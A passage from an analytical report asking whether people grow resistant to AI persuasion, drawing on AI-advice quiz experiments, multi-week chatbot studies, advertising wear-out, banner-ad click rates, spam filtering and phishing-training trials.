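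Liu and colleagues also considered whether people had grown tired of a repetitive style, and found mixed evidence. On average, 44.5% of the words in Claude's messages had appeared in its earlier messages to the same person, barely more than the 43.4% for humans. The figure for DeepSeek was 49.7%. But when a newer Claude model counted repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices, it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans.

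If quiz takers noticed those patterns, they may have come to see them as a tactic, in the way Friestad and Wright describe. But Claude also wrote about 70 words per question while the humans wrote 14, so its messages had more room for patterns to recur. Repetition also can't easily explain why people resisted wrong advice so much more than right advice, since the style was presumably much the same in both. Tiredness from reading long messages can't easily explain that difference either.

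### Why the decline can't be extended

If compliance with Claude kept falling at the same rate, Claude's lead over humans would disappear at the fourteenth question. Compliance would fall to 50% by the twenty-fourth, and after that people would choose the opposite of Claude's recommendation more often than not. The decline must level off somewhere, but ten questions are too few to show where.

The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before collecting the data. They could have looked at many other patterns, some of which would have appeared by chance. The similar result with DeepSeek makes chance a less likely explanation, but a study designed to measure the decline would be more convincing.

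A bigger problem is that about half the advice was deliberately wrong. Few everyday chatbots are that unreliable, and errors on quiz questions are unusually easy to catch because some people already know the answer. Political conversations often have no single right answer, and people are poor at noticing false claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with their participants. A benchmark built on political conversations therefore gives people much less to learn from.

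The quiz takers may also have learned only that their own persuader was unreliable. They had the same one throughout, and nobody told them whether it was an AI, so the quiz didn't test whether they would apply the lesson to other chatbots. Pairing people with a different AI persuader after the tenth question would show whether they had become more resistant to AI in general or whether the new persuader started with the full 13-point lead.

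Even learning about a single partner could affect a benchmark that uses the same people repeatedly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most of the people being persuaded had several conversations. The researchers didn't ask them whether they thought their partner was human because the question could have affected later conversations.

When people can't check what an AI tells them, being misled may not make them warier. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models argued for the theory with some people and against it with others, and could shift belief substantially in either direction. People who heard arguments for the theory rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments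 against it.

That comparison doesn't show whether trust rose in one group or fell in the other. But if bad advice always made people distrust AI, the group that heard the case for the conspiracy should have trusted it less. They probably had no way of knowing the advice was bad, and a new and detailed argument can feel like useful information.

### Four weeks of conversation

A quiz lasts minutes, but people gain experience with chatbots over months. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot in spring 2025, as part of a project called Talk2AI. Each person discussed the same topic every week (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths) with the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a small model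 from Mistral).

People first wrote at least 50 words about their own position. The AI replied, and the conversation continued for ten rounds. In the first three, the website offered ready-made challenges, including "Are you sure about what you wrote?" Afterwards, people rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

The ratings were stable, typically moving by about 10 points on a 100-point scale from one week to the next. People rarely jumped from one end to the other, and those who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Yet many people reported that the conversations had changed their views a fair amount, so people could feel influenced without giving up their original position.

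People who felt influenced by the AI one week tended to feel about as influenced the next, even though they had practised challenging it. If resistance had grown quickly, reported influence should have fallen each week. An automatic classifier flagged faulty reasoning in 14.5% of the AI's messages, which gave users something to challenge, though it also flagged 17% of the users' own messages. Unlike the quiz questions, these topics had no answer key that could make a mistake obvious.

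This is still weak evidence against learned resistance. The study had no control group that talked about something neutral, so it can't show how much the AI changed anyone's views in the first week or the fourth. People can also misjudge whether they changed their minds. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations. If the people who found the chatbot annoying or untrustworthy dropped out, the study lost those most likely to have become resistant.

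Carrillo and colleagues conclude that AI persuades mainly certain kinds of people. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said their views had changed. But the study had no control group, so it can't support the claim in its title that AI can persuade only susceptible people.

### How familiarity can raise trust

Experience could also make people easier to persuade. In most everyday use, people learn something very different from what Liu and colleagues' quiz taught, because the chatbot is meant to help and usually does.

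A simple model shows how the same amount of experience can push trust in opposite directions. Imagine someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. As they see more answers, their estimate becomes

$$\text{expected reliability} = \frac{8 + \text{right answers seen}}{10 + \text{all answers seen}}$$

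The estimate is 65% (13/20) after a ten-question quiz in which people catch all five wrong answers, and 90% (18/20) after ten correct answers about recipes and spreadsheets. A wrong answer they miss raises the estimate as much as a right one.

The real changes over weeks of ordinary use seem small. During the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' experiment, trust rose slightly and users' ratings of their experience with the chatbot went from 3.75 to 3.90 on a five-point scale. Users came to trust this chatbot more than they trusted AI in general, so part of what they learned was probably specific to this chatbot.

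That trust could still matter in conversations about politics, because someone who has found a chatbot reliable on questions they can check may also believe it on questions they can't. Carrillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's trust in an AI adviser depended on how much they had trusted it before. This explanation also fits the four-week experiment in which a chatbot corrected people's false beliefs, where its effect may have grown.

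However, the evidence that higher trust leads to more persuasion is weak. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert persuasion moved people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and other people by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Eight weeks with the covert persuader also made people slightly more suspicious of the chatbot without reducing their trust in it.

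Weeks of use didn't make people immune to persuasion. In the third week of the same experiment, before the covert persuasion began, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented social media favourably to some users and gave the others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

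### Are experienced users harder to persuade?

If experience builds resistance, heavy AI users should be harder to persuade than people who rarely use it, but so far they don't seem to be. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert persuasion worked better on people who had used the service most in the first four weeks, and on people who had reported moderate AI use before the study. Most of the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance, but heavy users showed no sign of having learned to resist.

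Two earlier studies had similar results. Experienced users in Gallegos and colleagues' study reacted to AI labels much like everyone else, and people who scored higher on Fan and colleagues' test of AI knowledge were no harder to persuade.

These comparisons share a weakness because people choose how much to use AI. Suppose sceptics would move by 6 points in a persuasion test and everyone else by 12, and two years of regular use makes a person 2 points harder to move. If the sceptics avoid chatbots and everyone else uses them regularly, after two years the users will move by 10 points and the sceptics by 6. The users would then look easier to persuade, even though experience had made every one of them more resistant.

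To avoid this problem, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people months of access to a chatbot, withhold it from others, and then test both groups with the same persuader. Velez and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because everyone in their experiment used the chatbot.

Their experiment also couldn't show whether repeated attempts at persuasion make people more resistant to a later one, because nobody in the covert group had the open conversation at the end.

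### Change across the public

Many more people now have experience with AI text, whether or not it makes them more resistant. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023.

Even a strong effect of experience would have been hard to see over those two years. If a model moved people with no ChatGPT experience by 10 points and people with experience by 5, its average effect would be about 9.2 points when 17% of participants had experience and 8.3 points when 34% did. A drop of less than a point would easily be hidden by differences in topics, prompts and models.

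AI has become more persuasive in published studies. Tadepalli describes a clear rise since 2023, from matching ordinary people to beating the best human persuaders. If audiences have grown more resistant, the effect has been too small to cancel out the improvement in models.

Polls about trust are also weak evidence about resistance, because Orchinik and Rand's warning weakened persuasion without clearly reducing trust. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported that people trusted the companies behind AI even less than the technology. Distrust of the companies may matter more than distrust of the technology, because it gives people a reason to suspect the company's motives when a chatbot starts to argue.

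Comparing the experiments by year would be a better way to look for a trend, but it wouldn't settle the question, because later trials usually test later models. The AI Trials Observatory, which Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released in November 2026, is a regularly updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues take one figure from it, an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations in belief in conspiracy theories across nine trials. A single average can't show whether the effect has grown or shrunk.

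A study could settle whether resistance grows with experience by testing the same model, with the same instructions, on comparable groups of new people several years apart. None of these studies did that. Chen, Kalla and Le tested Grok 4 twice, but only three months apart and with a different task the second time.

The closest thing to evidence of a trend is a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, summarised by the Social Science Research Council. It covers 24 publications with 33,801 participants and examines how credible people find AI-generated content, which is related to persuasion but not the same. Participants in newer studies found AI text more credible than those in older studies did, while scepticism about AI images and video grew.

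The result for text could have come from better models, more trusting readers or both. Image generators have also improved, and that makes the result for images harder to explain, because more realistic pictures should be easier to believe. If the studies are otherwise comparable, viewers must have become warier faster than the pictures became more convincing. That would show an audience learning to discount AI content, but the same may never happen with text, because knowing that an AI made something undermines a picture much more than a written argument.

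## Does advertising lose force as audiences get used to it?

Experiments clearly show that an advertisement loses force when the same people see it too often. It is much less certain that whole populations have become harder to persuade by advertising. Some long-run measures of advertising's effect have fallen steeply, but crowded web pages, a changing audience and better statistics could explain much of the fall.

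People can get used to a single advertisement, such as a radio jingle they have heard fifty times. They can get used to a technique, such as celebrity endorsement, and discount it no matter which brand uses it. They can also get used to a whole medium, such as banners on web pages, and stop looking at it. Someone tired of one jingle may still enjoy the next, but a habit of ignoring banners affects every advertiser that uses them. A persuasion benchmark recruits new people each round, so its score can fall only if they arrive with habits learned elsewhere.

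### Why one advertisement wears out

Marketers use the term "wear-out" for the loss of an advertisement's effect through repetition. A common explanation, the two-factor account, is that repetition makes a message both more familiar and more tedious. The first few exposures help people take the message in and feel comfortable with it. Later ones add little familiarity, but boredom and irritation keep growing, so the advertisement's effect rises at first and then falls.

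Suppose the first exposure adds 8 points of liking through familiarity, each later exposure adds half as much as the one before, and every exposure costs 1.5 points in tedium. The change in liking at exposure $n$ is then

$$\text{change}_n = \frac{8}{2^{\,n-1}} - 1.5$$

The first three exposures raise liking by 6.5, 2.5 and 0.5 points, to a peak of 9.5. The fourth lowers it by 0.5, and after the sixth it is 6.75, about where it was after the first.

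Cacioppo and Petty found a similar rise and fall in 1979, in experiments that the teaching note *Repeated Messages* summarises. People heard a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell, while negative thoughts about the message fell and then rose. The number of arguments people recalled had almost no correlation with how much their attitudes changed, so they didn't agree more just because they remembered more. Moderate repetition seems to have given them time to see the merits of the arguments, and further repetition made them tired of the message and eager to attack it.

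Advertisements may take longer than spoken arguments to wear out. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015), a meta-analysis, found that attitudes in experiments were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose steadily and did not level off before the eighth exposure. A short advertisement is probably less tiresome than a spoken argument played five times in a row, which may explain the later peak.

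Repetition can also change how carefully people think. In Claypool, Mackie and colleagues' *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing* (2004), repeating a message made people more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments when the subject was personally relevant, and less sensitive when it had little relevance to them. People who would pay a tax might therefore judge the case for changing it more carefully after hearing it several times, while everyone else stopped thinking about it. A weak argument would lose force mainly with the people who would pay.

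### When every message is new

Advertisers can delay wear-out by running several versions of an advertisement. In the earlier example, if new versions reduce the points lost to tedium from 1.5 to 0.2, liking keeps rising until the sixth exposure.

Schumann and colleagues (1990) compared cosmetic variation, which changes the look of an advertisement but keeps its argument, with substantive variation, which changes the argument. Cosmetic changes helped more when people had little reason to think about the product, and new arguments helped more when they had a good reason to.

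A language model can vary a message's wording and arguments at almost no cost, whereas new television advertisements are expensive. In its simulations of an American Senate campaign, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) assumes that each new advertisement costs $15,000 to produce. A campaign using AI could approach the same person many times without repeating a message, so wear-out would limit it much less than a television campaign.

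New wording won't help if people have tired of something the messages share. For example, readers could tire of the recurring sentence patterns in Liu and colleagues' AI advice without ever seeing the same text twice. They would be tired of a technique, and might react the same way to any new model that wrote in a similar style.

Wear-out of a single message should hardly affect a benchmark in which each participant sees a message only once. It could matter if the same panel members returned for several rounds and saw the same arguments each time.

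### From 44% to a third of 1%

Banner advertisements seem to have lost their force. The first ones appeared on the HotWired website in October 1994 (Bruner, 2005, *The Decade in Online Advertising*). AT&T's read, "Have you ever clicked your mouse right HERE? You will." One of the people involved told Digiday that its click-through rate, the share of appearances that led to a click, was initially 44%. Few people saw it, and counting an advertisement's appearances meant going through server logs by hand.

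Later figures are far lower, though they don't form a consistent series. Cyberbranding's *Banner Ad Survival* quotes Nielsen rates of 2.5% for 1995 and 0.34% for March 2000. ClickZ's *Are Click-Through Rates Really Declining?* gives an average of about 5% for 1997, followed by 2% and then 1%. Nielsen's 2000 rate was about a seventh of its 1995 rate and less than a hundredth of the rate for AT&T's banner. The comparison with 1995 is more useful, because AT&T's banner was a novelty that only a small group of early web users saw.

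Experience with banners probably explains part of the fall in click rates. MASB (2010), a marketing standards body, summarises a study of eight months of website records from 1995. Each additional exposure to a banner made a click less likely, but by a smaller amount each time. New and infrequent visitors also clicked more than regular ones.

That study followed people only until they clicked. Those who click most readily leave the sample first, so the people who remain look less responsive even if no individual has changed. People in the study varied widely in how readily they clicked, so this effect could account for some of the apparent wear-out unless the statistical model fully captured those differences.

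### Newcomers and crowded pages

The web's audience was also changing. ClickZ reported that at a 1998 panel, the advertising executive Ellen Comley attributed falling click-through rates to adoption, presumably meaning that the web was spreading beyond its early enthusiasts. Bruner notes that half of American homes had internet access by 2001.

A change in audience can by itself cause a large fall in the average click rate. Suppose enthusiasts click on 10% of the banners they see and everyone else clicks on 1%. If enthusiasts see half of all banners, the average rate is 5.5%. If the audience grows until enthusiasts see only 5% of banners, the average falls to 1.45%, even though neither group's click rate has changed.

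The 1995 records don't fit this explanation neatly, because new visitors to a site clicked more than regulars. If people new to the web did the same, their arrival should have raised the average. But a site's new visitors may have used the web for years, so the records don't rule the explanation out.

Web pages also became more crowded. If a person clicks on one advertisement for every twenty pages they visit, a site with one banner per page has a click-through rate of 5%. With five banners per page, the rate is 1%, although the person clicks just as often. As late as 2003, Bruner writes, sites had far more advertising space than advertisers wanted to buy. In 2004, the largest sites began to replace clusters of small advertisements with fewer, bigger ones. A rise in clicks per advertisement on those pages would have been a sign that crowding had held the rate down.

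A banner ad may persuade people even if they don't click on it. Drèze and Hussherr used eye-tracking and a large survey to investigate why click-through rates had "plummeted". According to MASB's summary, people saw 49% of the banners and many seemed to be avoiding them, but a memory test with 807 people showed that the banners still had an effect.

INFORMS's *O.R. Study Faults Reliance on Click-Through Rates to Assess Banner Ads* (2002) describes another study, which found that people who saw more banners were more likely to buy, even without clicking. That link may not be entirely causal, since people who spend more time online may both see more banners and buy more. Still, the two studies together suggest that people learned to look away from banners and click on fewer of them, not that the banners they noticed had stopped working.

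### Does extra advertising sell less than it used to?

Sales are closer than clicks to what advertisers care about. Economists measure the response with an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1% change in advertising:

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\text{percentage change in sales}}{\text{percentage change in advertising}}$$

If a brand that sells 100,000 jars of coffee a month increases its advertising by 10%, its monthly sales rise by 2.2%, or 2,200 jars, at an elasticity of 0.22, and by 1.2%, or 1,200 jars, at an elasticity of 0.12.

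The average short-term advertising elasticity was 0.22 in a 1984 meta-analysis by Assmus, Farley and Lehmann. It was 0.12 in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011), which combined 872 estimates from 57 studies. At first sight, the drop suggests that advertising had lost almost half its force.

The trend within the newer data is less clear. The abstract of that paper, an earlier version of the published article, calls the average "relatively stable" between 1964 and 2004. But *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) describes the published analysis as finding a decline.

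Korkames and colleagues think the averages have fallen mainly because methods have improved. Researchers and journals tend to favour results that show advertising working, so a simple average of published estimates is too high. In their own collection, a simple average gives a short-term elasticity of 0.09. Giving precise estimates more weight and correcting for selective publication reduces it to 0.0008, which is indistinguishable from zero. With that elasticity, the coffee brand's extra advertising would sell about 8 more jars. The change in method alone lowers the estimate by about 99%, compared with a drop of about 45% between the 1984 and 2011 averages.

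Other work also suggests the early figures were too high. MSI's *How Well Do TV Ads Really Work?* reports a study that used Nielsen data to estimate an elasticity for each brand. The study controlled for other influences on sales and found smaller effects than those in the published literature.

Korkames and colleagues also looked for a time trend in the original studies and found that elasticities had, if anything, risen slightly, by 0.00004 a year. They put the total rise over 50 years at 0.02, but their annual figure implies only 0.002. Either way, there is no sign that the public was growing resistant to advertising.

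Internet advertising had the highest elasticity of the media compared, which would be surprising if web users had become immune to advertising after the 1990s. But internet advertising includes much more than banners, so advertisers may have replaced a format people ignored with others they noticed. People could tire of each format in turn without advertising as a whole becoming less effective.

Elasticities are also a limited measure of resistance because they show only what a little more advertising adds for brands that already advertise. A well-known brand may gain almost nothing from another 10% because its existing advertising has already had most of the effect it can, and Korkames and colleagues warn against concluding from such a result that advertising has no effect. Sethuraman and colleagues found higher elasticities for products early in their life cycle than for mature ones, so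 the average would also fall if researchers studied more mature products. An AI benchmark avoids the problem of measuring only additional exposure because it compares people who had a persuasive conversation with people who had none.

### What worked in one election and not the next

Hewitt and colleagues analysed tests much more like an AI benchmark. The company Swayable ran these 146 experiments for American campaigns around the 2018 and 2020 elections, with almost 500,000 participants and 617 video advertisements. All the advertisements supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Participants watched one of them or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Many also rated how favourably they saw the candidate.

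The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020, the effect was 1.2 points in non-presidential races and 0.8 in the presidential race. The drop from 2.3 to 1.2 points is not enough on its own to conclude that voters became twice as hard to persuade in two years.

But the candidates and the survey had also changed. Some 2018 questions had a "no opinion" option, and people who had watched the unrelated video chose it more often. The analysis left those answers out, which may have shifted all the estimates for that year. The two 2020 averages also differ from each other, although the experiments ran over much the same period. Voters already knew a great deal about the presidential candidates, so advertisements may have had less to add.

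Hewitt and colleagues then examined whether particular techniques worked consistently. Research assistants had rated each advertisement's features, including its tone, its use of facts, the emotions it appealed to and who delivered the message. The researchers ran 39 comparisons across the three groups of elections, and only one gave a consistent and statistically significant result. In that comparison, pushier advertisements did more to improve people's opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 contests, though not their voting intentions. Both sets were from the same year, so the result doesn't show that a technique kept working from one election to the next.

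This inconsistency could be due to chance. Most advertisements in 2020 had similar effects on voting intentions, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 points, so a feature with a small but lasting advantage could reach statistical significance in one set of elections and miss it in another. The features were also not randomly assigned, so an apparent benefit of angry advertisements might come from the candidates who used them.

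Even if the changes are real, familiarity may not have caused them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that an advertisement's effect depends on current events and on what voters have heard from the other side. A candidate's record, for example, may be a better subject for an advertisement just after an opponent has attacked it than when nobody has mentioned it. If people were getting tired of popular techniques, the most common ones should lose their advantage first, but the study did not test for that.

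Whatever the cause, campaigns should test their advertisements again at each election. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, the best plan was to spend about 10–13% of the media budget on making and testing different versions.

### What a paid audience leaves out

Audience drift in an AI benchmark would most resemble the decline of an advertising medium. New participants haven't seen the benchmark's messages before, but they may have used chatbots for years, just as people visiting a website for the first time in 2000 were already used to skipping banner ads.

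The comparison with banner ads is limited because web users learned to ignore banners in large part by not looking at them, while participants in a persuasion benchmark are paid to look. Suppose half of web users notice a banner and it moves those people by 4 points, for an average effect of 2 points across all users. If only a tenth notice it some years later, the average falls to 0.4 points. An experiment that makes everyone look at the banner would find an effect of 4 points both times. A persuasion benchmark could miss a similar decline for AI if people mostly learned to close the chat window.

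Screening can widen this gap. Hewitt and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check before the videos began, a sensible way to remove careless answers. But if people who have learned to tune out persuasion are also more likely to fail such checks, the remaining sample will be easier to persuade than the public.

A benchmark can exaggerate a decline as well as miss one, particularly if it keeps using a technique that people have grown used to. If long lists of facts became so familiar that the fact-heavy prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments lost its advantage, a benchmark using that prompt would fall from 10.6 points to 8.3, or by about a fifth. A campaign would have no reason to keep that prompt, because it could test others until it found one that worked better. Trying a new prompt costs far less than filming a new advertisement.

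## Did readers or filters weaken spam?

Filters seem to have done much more than readers to weaken spam. Software now stops nearly all of it before anyone sees it, while training people to spot fraudulent email barely changes how often they fall for it. If the same happens with AI persuasion, the public could become well protected against unwanted AI messages without becoming any harder to persuade. A persuasion benchmark wouldn't measure that protection, because its participants read every message.

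For spam to work, it has to reach someone, and that person has to act on it:

$$\text{responses per message sent} = D \times A$$

$D$ is the share of messages that reach a reader, and $A$ is the share of those readers who respond. Filters lower $D$, and wariness lowers $A$. One response for every 10,000 messages could mean that 1% arrived and 1% of readers responded, or that all of them arrived and 0.01% of readers responded. We therefore can't tell from the sender's response rate alone whether filters or wariness lowered it.

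### From hand-written rules to learned ones

Early spam filters used handwritten rules. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes six months spent writing them. Just looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of genuine mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more genuine mail. Graham thought that for most people, losing a genuine email was about ten times as bad as receiving spam.

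Graham then let a program find the clues. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 genuine ones, and used the counts to estimate the chance that an email containing that word was spam. For each new email, it combined the estimates for the fifteen most telling words. Suppose an email contains one word with a spam probability of 97% and another with 99%. If the words count as independent evidence, the combined probability is

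$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.99}{0.97 \times 0.99 + 0.03 \times 0.01} \approx 99.97\%$$

Words typical of genuine mail lower the probability in the same way, so a single suspicious word isn't enough to flag a message from a friend. Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no genuine ones. In an interview published by USENIX, a computing association, Graham said that earlier filters of this kind had worked so badly that people concluded filtering was hopeless.

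*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users and blocks over 99.9% of spam, malicious software and phishing (fraudulent email that tries to steal passwords or get people to open harmful links). *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (9to5Google, 2024) reports that a large language model had helped Gmail block 20% more spam than before. In the first month of that holiday season, 35% fewer scams reached inboxes than a year earlier.

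A filter that blocks 99.9% of spam still lets a lot through. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* puts the number of blocked spam emails at nearly 10 million a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If another 0.1% gets through, people receive about 14 million spam emails a day. The true number could be higher, because Google can count a missed message only if someone or something later recognises it as spam.

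Readers also help the filters. Graham proposed a separate delete button for spam, so that people's choices would train their own filters, and Google's language model processes 1,000 times as many user reports a day as the company's earlier system did. A few careful readers can therefore protect everyone else. If a spammer sends a message to a million people and one in a thousand reports it, the email provider gets 1,000 reports. Private conversations with a chatbot offer less of this protection, because each one is different and only one person sees it.

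### Why a filter's test score goes out of date

A spam filter learns which features of an email go with spam. Computer scientists call a change in that relationship over time concept drift. Drift can make a filter score higher in a test on old mail than it would on new mail. Suppose a filter catches 99.5% of last year's spam. This year, a fifth of all spam is of a new kind, and the filter catches only 60% of that. If it still catches 99.5% of the rest, its overall rate falls to 91.6%, so it misses 84 of every 1,000 spam messages instead of 5.

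*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes this decline as the usual result of spammers changing their tactics, and notes that collecting and labelling new mail to retrain a filter is expensive. It proposes a group of filters that can detect when they are probably getting worse and retrain themselves. Tactics can change quickly. According to Google's security whitepaper for business customers, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

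Spam changes partly because of filters, whereas some concept drift, such as seasonal change in shoppers' tastes, would happen without them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that ordinary methods for handling drift don't allow for this, and they treat filtering as a game. The filter's owner loses something with each mistake. The sender gains when a message gets through, but loses something with each change to it. The sender therefore looks for the change that would fool the filter with the smallest loss, and makes it only if that loss is less than the gain. The filter's owner can work out which changes would be worthwhile for the sender and prepare for them.

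In experiments on spam, this approach did much better than a standard filter. But the model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, and the analysis mostly covers a single move by each player. Real spammers and filter designers have to guess these costs, and they keep responding to each other's moves.

Filters have an advantage because an advertisement rewritten to look like ordinary mail may no longer sell anything. Graham made the same argument, and predicted that good enough filters would make spam so unprofitable that spammers would stop sending it. They haven't stopped, as Google's figure of 10 million a minute shows.

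The share of spam that Google says it blocks has hardly changed. Google was already claiming 99.9% when Firstpost (2019) reported that new filters were stopping another 100 million spam messages a day. The filters have improved since, so senders have probably adapted too. The rounded figure could also hide progress, because going from 99.9% to 99.99% would cut the spam that gets through by nine-tenths.

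If a persuasion benchmark tests the newest model each year, a steady score could likewise hide changes in both audiences and models. Developers would find it easier to adapt than spammers do, because a chatbot can switch to a different argument without becoming less convincing, while a spammer's changes tend to make the message sell less.

### Twenty-eight sales

Response rates to spam are extremely low, which could suggest that the public has learned to ignore it. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues made the first large measurement of these rates in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where they could count visitors. The study covered three campaigns and 469 million emails.

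The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million emails, and mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the website, and 28 people tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million attempted emails.

The researchers couldn't count how many emails reached an inbox, because mail services and users filter mail differently. But they sent the same spam to their own test accounts, and applying those results to the whole campaign shows how much the missing count matters.

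| If the share of emails reaching an inbox was | Emails in inboxes | Visits per 1,000 emails in inboxes |
|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (everything that mail servers accepted) | 82.7 million | 0.13 |
| 0.131% (as with the researchers' own department's filter) | 455,000 | 23 |
| 0.00683% (as with their Gmail accounts) | 24,000 | 443 |

In the first case, readers ignored almost everything. In the second, they responded about as often as people respond to postal advertising, for which Kanich and colleagues cite an average response rate of 2.15%. The third case is not believable, so most visitors probably had weaker filters than Gmail's. The same 10,522 visits could have come from a very wary public or a fairly responsive one.

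Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. The United States had the lowest response rate, while India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest. Countries that responded more to the pharmacy emails generally responded more to the other campaigns too, so interest in particular products doesn't explain the differences. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect the quality of filtering and how much people had learned about spam, but their data can't separate the two effects.

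The results are clearer for people who clicked, because filters could no longer affect what they did. Only about 0.3% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. The other two campaigns invited people to download what looked like electronic postcard software, and about 8% of visitors ran it. (The researchers had replaced the spammers' malicious program with a harmless one.) A single rate of "resistance to spam" would hide the fact that the same public, in the same year, was about thirty times as likely to run the software as to try to buy from the pharmacy.

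The pharmacy campaign may have made money despite its tiny response rate. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, but the researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the Storm network. They estimated that the whole network could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam, but warned that their rates might not apply to other campaigns. Sending the study's emails at the market price would have cost more than $25,000, far more than the purchases would have brought in. The operators probably avoided that cost by using their own network.

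### When a few victims are enough

Some frauds can survive when almost everybody recognises them. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at emails that promise a share of a fortune. In one online collection, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, although the story was so notorious that most people would have laughed at it.

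Herley argues that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but the correspondence that follows takes a lot of work. People who reply and then become suspicious waste the scammer's time. An absurd story puts them off at the start, so most of those who do reply are gullible enough to pay. A more believable email would probably find more victims, but it would also attract so many other replies that the scammer would earn less. This is an economic model, not evidence of what scammers think, but it shows that a low response rate can be part of a successful fraud.

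The model also shows when wariness protects people. If $G$ is the profit from a victim and $C$ is the cost of pursuing someone who never pays, then pursuing everyone who replies is profitable only if

$$\text{share who would pay} > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If a scammer makes $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 in labour on each failed attempt, the scammer breaks even only if at least one in 101 people who reply will pay. If victims are rarer than that, the scammer has to be more selective and will miss some people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, making potential victims ten times rarer cuts the number the scammer can profitably attack by a factor of 24. So when more people are careful, gullible people are safer too, because they become too expensive to find.

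AI could remove much of that protection. If a chatbot handles the correspondence for 10 cents a person, the scammer needs only one paying victim in about 20,000. The fraud would become more profitable even if the public stayed just as wary.

The average effect in a persuasion benchmark can hide a small group of people who are very easy to persuade. An average of half a point could mean that everyone moved by half a point, or that one person in a hundred moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. If most people became more resistant, the average would fall, but the people most at risk might be as easy to persuade as ever.

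### Training people to spot phishing

Many employers try to make their staff warier by sending them fake phishing emails and giving a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, tested this in a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one fake email in each of eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

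Training lowered the share who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered much more.

| What the email was about | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| A problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| A traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

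In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The result was weak partly because few people paid attention to the training. Employees ended more than half of the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one and didn't finish, but more careful people may be more likely to finish. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing worked as well as training.

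Orchinik and Rand's warning about AI persuasion worked much better, but participants read it just before they talked with the chatbot. The hospital's employees had their lesson at least a month before the next fake email, which arrived during a working day.

The trial also showed by accident how well filters can work. The hospital had to set its email system to let the fake messages through, but in two of the months staff got the settings wrong for one part of the control group, and the ordinary filter quarantined nearly all the messages sent to that part. Training, by comparison, prevented only a small share of the clicks. The fake messages came from a commercial library of templates, though, so they may have been easier to catch than a real attack.

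Employees whose filters usually catch phishing may not be good at spotting it themselves. When the filter let the fake emails through, a median of 10% of employees clicked each time. Better fakes could raise the click rate far more than training lowers it. If a fraudster used AI to replace an email that fools 2% of people with one that fools 10%, the 8-point increase would be nearly five times the reduction from training.

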